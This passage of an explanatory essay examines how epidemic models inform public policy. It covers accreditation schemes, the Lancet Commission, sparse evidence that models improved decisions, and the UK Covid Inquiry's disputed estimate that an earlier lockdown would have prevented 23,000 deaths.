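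The other proposal is accreditation, a formal decision by the organisation that will use the model that it is good enough for a particular purpose. The US Coast Guard's procedure, set out in a 2006 document, shows how this can work:

1. Staff decide whether simulation suits the problem at all, and write down what they will use the model for.
2. They set the criteria that the model must meet.
3. An accreditor draws up a plan for assessing the model, and a separate accreditation authority approves the plan.
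4. The authority issues a written decision, which may accept the whole model or limit how staff can use it.
5. If the model stays in use and later changes go beyond set thresholds, the process starts again.

The amount of testing depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. If the people involved cannot agree, the chief of staff decides.

The Malmö researchers adapted this procedure for civilian governments. An accreditation unit, independent of both the modellers and the policymakers, sets the tests and the standards for passing them, and the modellers include those tests in their own plan. After the government has acted, it evaluates both the policy and the model. The unit would have a similar role to the independent assurer that British departments already need under the AQuA Book.

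In the imaginary city, the unit could require the model to predict the fall in transmission during the next school holiday to within five percentage points. The city's model missed by 15 points, so the health department would have known that it failed before relying on it. The unit could also withhold the test data until the modellers had finished, so that they could not adjust the model to match.

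Accreditation takes time and money, and *[In]Credible Models* recommends it only for models that will support decisions. Even for those models, it would be hard to complete in an emergency such as March 2020, when ministers had days to act. A government could accredit a pandemic model between epidemics, but a new virus would bring new parameters and new behaviour, so the model would probably need at least some retesting.

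The standards for passing are also harder to set for epidemic models than for many military ones. A model for training soldiers usually simulates processes people already understand, while an agent-based model of an epidemic depends on how people will react to something new. *[In]Credible Models* suggests that such models can still rank policies under stated assumptions, and makes modellers responsible for explaining why the ranking may not hold in reality. An accreditation unit would then need evidence about the ranking as well as a good match with past case counts.

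The Coast Guard's procedure shows that an agency can run such a system, but not whether its accredited models led to better advice than other models would have.

### The Lancet Commission

Some obstacles to using models well lie outside the models, such as how officials put questions to modellers and explain the answers to the public. A commission of researchers convened with the medical journal *The Lancet* took these up. Under *Lancet Commission for Strengthening the Use of Epidemiological Modelling* (2023), a plan from Thailand's Health Intervention and Technology Assessment Program (HITAP), the members would study how different countries choose questions for modellers, who checks the assumptions, and how governments and journals review the results, and then make recommendations.

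Mark Jit, an economist and modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, and Wanrudee Isaranuwatchai, a health economist at HITAP, chair the commission. Its members include Stephen Lim of the forecasting institute IHME; Marc Lipsitch, the first director of CDC's forecasting centre; and specialists in ethics and social science. The Gates Foundation and a partnership hosted by the United Nations Development Programme support it.

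*How modelling can better support public health policy making* introduced the commission in *The Lancet* in December 2023. Chaturvedi and colleagues expected the commission to help with the shortage of widely used guidelines. HITAP's project page lists no report from it, and web and news searches in early December 2026 found none.

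## Why claims of usefulness run ahead of reported evaluation

Most published models are described as useful, but fewer come with evidence that anyone tested them. Part of the difficulty is deciding what "useful" means. A model with wrong numbers can still lead a government to the right choice, so the government needs to know whether it decided better with the model than it would have without it. In May 2020 Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York, dismissed the projection models he had received with the words "They were all wrong", as if a model were useful only when its numbers come true.

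In the earlier example, a city can vaccinate either its schoolchildren or its over-65s. If the model's assumed death rates are right, 560 people die when the children get the vaccine and 300 when the over-65s do. If the health department favoured the children until it saw these projections and then switched, using the model saved 260 lives. If the department had favoured the over-65s all along, using the model saved nobody, however accurate it was. If the true death rates are those in the case where two errors cancel, switching to the over-65s leads to 300 deaths instead of 275, so using the model caused 25 extra deaths even though its prediction of 300 was correct.

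```
lives saved by the model = deaths under the choice made without it
                         − deaths under the choice made with it
```

Officials can count only the second quantity. To estimate the first, someone has to guess what the department would have chosen and what would have followed.

The nine criteria in *All Models Are Wrong, but Can They Be Useful?* do not measure whether a model changes decisions. The reviewers describe them as widely cited indicators, not a validated list.

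### How rarely anyone measures usefulness

For *The utility of infectious disease modelling in informing decisions for outbreak response*, Rao, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) searched for peer-reviewed articles from 2019 onwards that evaluated, or at least reflected on, the use of models in real outbreaks. They excluded papers with only a theoretical link to policy. From 4,007 search results and 12 articles suggested by experts, they kept 33.

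None of the 33 accounts objectively assessed whether the modelling had been useful. In 31, modellers described their own work and what they thought had made it useful. The other two gave the views of decision-makers, in Nigeria and North Carolina. Rao and colleagues point out that authors may prefer not to write about advice that officials ignored or that went badly, so the accounts probably lean towards successes.

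As a rough test, the North Carolina officials trusted results more when several teams agreed than when the teams diverged. This works only if the teams did not all use the same estimates.

Rao's team may have missed some measurements. To keep the search manageable, it left out studies of vaccines, drugs, cost-effectiveness or single COVID-19 restrictions. It also left out work that had not been peer reviewed, and much of the modelling that governments use never reaches a journal.

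Interviews can show how modelling advice travels through a government, but they have the same problem. For *How does policy modelling work in practice?* (Hadley, Rich and colleagues, 2025), Liza Hadley interviewed 15 modellers and 12 scientific advisers or government officials from 12 countries and Hong Kong. The team acknowledges that the interviews show only how people perceived the use of modelling. The team also excluded countries whose governments had made little or no use of models, which a researcher would need for a comparison.

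When Hadley asked interviewees about their biggest mistake, some said they had leaned too far towards the worst case, while others said they had underestimated deaths or played down what the models predicted. The answers are anonymous, and each may be right about the interviewee's own country. They don't establish which error was more common or did more harm.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

Measuring usefulness requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry relied on such an estimate in its report on political decisions, published on 20 November 2025. Britain locked down on 23 March 2020. According to the executive summary, modelling "has established" that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000.

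The number comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), an Imperial College London team that included Neil Ferguson. They built a compartmental model with random variation, age groups, care homes and stages of hospital care, and fitted it separately to seven regions of England with a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. The data included deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds, test results and antibody surveys. The antibody surveys let them estimate how deadly the virus was, which was not possible with Report 9's calibration to deaths. The fitted model followed both waves of 2020 well, although its care-home deaths peaked lower and slightly later than the real ones.

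The team then moved the lockdown a week earlier in the model. First-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% interval from 15,900 to 38,400. If the 48,600 is right, the extra week would have saved between 10,200 and 32,700 lives. *The 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Knock, Whittles and Lees, 2020), the first version of the analysis, estimated that deaths would have fallen from 36,700 to 15,700. Modelled first-wave deaths rose by almost a third between the two versions, but the estimate of lives saved rose only from 21,000 to 23,000, so the share of deaths prevented fell from 57% to 47%.

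Ed Humpherson, head of the statistics regulator, complained to the Inquiry in February 2026. In his letter, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, he objected that the words "established" and "would have been reduced" in the summary overstated how certain the estimate was, and that the model had not simulated what the summary described. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the team had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures that the government announced on 16 March a week earlier. Humpherson did not dispute the Inquiry's conclusions about when to lock down.

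The second objection matters more than it may seem. Suppose the imaginary city has 1,000 new infections a day on 9 March, and this number triples in a week without restrictions but rises by half in a week with voluntary ones.

| | Infections a day on 16 March | Infections a day when lockdown starts |
|---|---|---|
| What happened: voluntary measures on 16 March, lockdown on 23 March | 3,000 | 4,500 |
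| Both a week earlier | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Lockdown alone a week earlier, with no voluntary measures before it | 3,000 | 3,000 |

If infections fall equally fast under every lockdown, the number of later infections is proportional to the last column. Moving both measures cuts later infections by two-thirds, and moving only the lockdown cuts them by one-third. The Inquiry's sentence described moving only the lockdown, but its figure of 23,000 came from moving both, so it is probably too high. Neither side's letter gives an estimate for the lockdown alone.

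Knock and colleagues wrote only of starting the lockdown a week earlier. Their paper passed peer review and was in print for more than four years before the regulator learned the full scenario by asking Ferguson. Listing the date of each measure in each simulation would have made that scenario clear.

In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was "too definitive". Connah pointed out that the body of the report uses "estimated" and "could have", and that the Inquiry's chair had relied on all the evidence, not only this model. The Inquiry has since added checks on the statistics in its summaries. Its broad conclusion does not depend on the number, because if infections were multiplying every week, an earlier lockdown would have prevented some first-wave deaths in almost any model.

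By then the number was being reported without its uncertainty. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reported that the week's delay had led to 23,000 more deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* introduces the figure with the words "Modelling shows".

Two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, went further than the regulator. They argued that the Inquiry had turned a "what if" into a historical fact, even though it had criticised ministers for confusing scenarios with forecasts (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). That criticism is fair. They were wrong to add that the modelling had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, since *Science Translational Medicine* published it, but peer review had not revealed the missing detail.

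### Testing the explanations

Researchers have offered several reasons why so many publications claim a model is useful but report little testing of it. Each reason has implications that can be checked against the published counts.

| Explanation | What the counts should show if it is the main cause | Do they? |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Reporting improves as the emergency eases, and is better for long-standing diseases | For validation over time, but not for code or for long-standing diseases |
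| Lack of data | Checks that need data are rare, and the others are common | Mostly the reverse |
| Teams did the checks but did not write them up | Models hold up when outsiders examine them | Often not |
| Journals and funders do not enforce standards | Reporting is better where somebody requires it | Yes, though careful teams may choose stricter places |
| Nobody can observe a policy that was not adopted | Authors check forecasts more often than policy comparisons | Yes, but this cannot explain missing code |
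| Claims of usefulness cost nothing | Authors make the claim whether or not they have tested the model | Partly |

Time pressure is one possible explanation, and it fits the trend in agent-based COVID-19 studies well. The share reporting validation roughly doubled between 2020 and 2023. The share that built on an existing model rose from about 24% to nearly 40%, as one would expect once teams no longer had to start from nothing.

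Time pressure does not explain why the rate of code sharing stayed flat or why few studies used a standard protocol. A team can upload its code in minutes, although making old code readable may take weeks, as it did for CovidSim. An emergency also cannot explain the gaps in papers on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, because modellers of these diseases had decades of data and no urgent deadline from government. In the two reviews of those models, modellers shared code for about a fifth of them and mentioned validation in 37% of papers, and reporting did not improve over the years.

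Many of the COVID-19 papers also appeared too late to be excused by a ministerial deadline. The modellers may have been in a hurry for other reasons. In March 2020, a group of social-simulation researchers warned that a race for academic relevance could lead modellers to neglect good practice.

Lack of data was an obstacle. Of the 33 articles that Rao and colleagues reviewed, 13 mention problems such as late or inconsistent reports. An early lack of data also fits the rise in validation, because modelers had far more data to compare their models with in 2023 than in 2020. The rise therefore does not show whether validation was rarer earlier because data or time was short.

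Missing data does not seem to be the main reason evaluation goes unreported, because the checks that need no data were among the rarest. A team needs data to calibrate a model or test it against events, but not to check its code or describe the program in a standard format. About half of the agent-based studies reported calibration, 13% reported verifying the code and 7% used a standard protocol to describe the program.

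Some teams surely ran checks that they did not report, which probably accounts for much of the missing verification. Advisory groups may also have compared models without publishing the results. How often they could compare models depended on how many modellers their country had. According to Hadley and colleagues, several teams in Britain, Kenya and New Zealand could work on the same question, while Hong Kong, Japan and Peru each relied on a single team. South Africa had so few modellers that its teams divided the questions among themselves.

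Unwritten checks probably don't explain the whole gap between claims and reported evaluation, because outsiders who looked closely often found problems. Researchers could fully reproduce only four of 100 randomly chosen infectious-disease studies, and reviewers found at least one error in nearly all of the company models submitted to NICE. Readers also cannot rely on checks they don't know about, so when a paper claims that its model can guide policymakers, the evidence has to be somewhere policymakers can see it.

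There is suggestive evidence that enforcing rules improves reporting. Papers by teams that worked under the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's rules had better reporting, and code sharing differs between journals. However, better teams may have been more likely to join the Hub or publish in stricter journals.

According to the review of the 536 studies, several journals recommend standard protocols and code archives, but few require them. A strict rule at one journal would change little, because the studies appeared in 261 outlets and authors who disliked the rule could publish elsewhere.

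Funders could have a wider influence, but there is less evidence about them. Hadley's interviewees in New Zealand and South Africa had failed to find long-term money for their national modelling groups, and both countries had closed their formal committees. Once a group has closed, it cannot compare its advice with what happened. In these cases governments paid for advice during the emergency but not for later checks on whether it had been good.

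Another part of the gap arises because nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy a government rejected. Three-quarters of the US papers with short-term COVID-19 predictions compared them with later data, while only about a third of the agent-based studies, most of which explored policies or other "what if" questions, reported validation. The two reviews defined their checks differently, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with this explanation.

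This explanation is only partial. Among the agent-based studies, those that claimed to be useful for policy reported validation more often than the others. A team that cannot observe a hypothetical policy can also still share its code, describe its model and test it under the policy that was in force. The explanation does account for Rao and colleagues' finding that none of their 33 articles had measured whether a model led to a better decision, since that is hard to measure when the alternative never took place.

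The last explanation is that **authors can claim usefulness without having to support the claim**. Of the 354 agent-based studies that claimed to be useful, 293 reported no involvement by stakeholders such as officials or head teachers. Stakeholders had used the results to make a decision in at most 16. Few reporting guidelines would stop an author from adding an unsupported sentence about guiding policy.

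Studies that claimed to be useful for policy reported validation more often than those that did not, but most still reported none. Of all 536 studies, 35% reported some validation, compared with 41% of those that made the claim.

Comparing preprints with their published journal versions would directly test whether reviewers and editors remove unsupported claims. If they do, claims that a model can guide policy should disappear more often from papers without validation than from papers with it.

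Together these tests suggest that the gaps have different causes. Shortages of time and data explain some of the missing validation in 2020. Weak enforcement better explains the missing code and documentation, since those gaps changed little as the emergency eased. Much of the missing verification appears to have been done but not reported.

### Rigour against speed

People who study or advise on modelling disagree about how much this matters. Some want stricter standards even in a crisis. In *Computational Models That Matter During a Global Pandemic Outbreak*, published on 31 March 2020, Squazzoni, Polhill and colleagues asked agent-based modellers to build their models with open-source software, document them with standard protocols, and archive them in a permanent repository before submitting a paper. They accepted that this would slow the response to the pandemic, but thought the gain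 in long-term credibility justified the delay.

The call for rigour was based on two concerns. If a model that has guided public decisions turns out to contain a mistake, the whole field loses credibility. And teams that build from scratch, when they could extend a model that others have already assessed, waste effort that is needed in a crisis. The journal that published the call promised to have experts review the code of every COVID-19 model it considered. Yet the journal had received, accepted and published the call on a single day, which suggests that even supporters of rigour thought some work was too urgent to delay.

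Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, published a manifesto with colleagues the same year. The review *All Models Are Wrong, but Can They Be Useful?* summarises its advice to modellers, which is to be open about assumptions and limitations, share their work, develop models with the people affected, and avoid false precision. Saltelli had also helped to develop sensitivity auditing, in which an auditor varies a model's inputs and also asks who chose the question, which assumptions are unstated, and whether someone has understated the uncertainty to make the answer look firmer.

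The Inquiry's number would have failed such an audit early, because an auditor who asked which measures had changed in the simulation would have found the problem that the regulator found in 2026. A sensitivity analysis would have missed it, because it would have varied the inputs but not the scenario.

The reformers' most serious argument is about what models leave out. Squazzoni and colleagues warn that a model of infections gives ministers no information about businesses, schooling or mental health, and can narrow the debate to the outcomes it covers. Hadley's interviews support this. Modellers in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and Peru reported some work on trade-offs with costs or other aspects of health, but interviewees in Britain, France and Colombia said there was none. Even a model thoroughly validated for deaths can therefore be a poor basis for deciding whether to close schools.

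Others think an approximate model delivered in time is better than none. The review of the 536 studies cites the epidemiologists Inga Holmdahl and Caroline Buckee, who argued in 2020 that models can be wrong and still be useful. If cases double every three to five days, a week's delay means 2.6 to five times as many cases. Knock and colleagues estimated that locking down a week later would have raised first-wave deaths in England from 48,600 to 132,800. Holding back a roughly correct answer for a week of checking could therefore do more harm than most of the errors the checking would catch.

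Ministers have to make decisions even when they have no model. They then rely on their own guesses about how fast a disease will spread, which nobody can inspect. A rough projection can also be enough. Report 9's estimate of the shortage of intensive-care beds could have been far too high without changing the advice.

The Inquiry found that SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, gave high-quality advice "at extreme pace", but that the government had not clearly told the group what it wanted to achieve. That weakens the complaint that advisers should have validated their models properly, because a model can be validated only for a particular purpose, and ministers had not settled on one. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the Inquiry that the scenarios "were not meant to be predictions". By that account, much of the misuse happened after the modellers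 had finished.

The two groups disagree less than they appear to, because most checks take less than a week. Report 9 already contained an interval for the death rate, and adding a range of projected deaths to the summary would have taken a few hours at most. A colleague can work through a hand calculation in an afternoon. The argument from urgency applies only to a few slow checks, such as comparing projections with new data or having another team build its own model. It also applies only to advice given to a minister, not to a paper published a year later and presented as useful to policymakers.

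The reformers' case for richer models of human behaviour is weaker. Squazzoni and colleagues concede that such models take longer to build, and in the contest on artificial Ebola outbreaks, complicated models forecast no better than simple ones. Comparing policies is a different task from forecasting and may need the extra detail. In the imaginary city, for example, the effect of closing schools depended on where the children went instead.

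Neither side can show that its approach leads to better decisions, because hardly anyone has measured whether decisions improved. Rao and colleagues propose that modellers and decision-makers agree on criteria before the work starts and judge the result against them. A health department could start by writing down what it would do about the schools, and why, before it sees any projections. This would take ten minutes and would later show whether the model had changed the decision. To find out whether the change saved lives, the department would still need to compare itself with a similar city that chose differently, or use another model.
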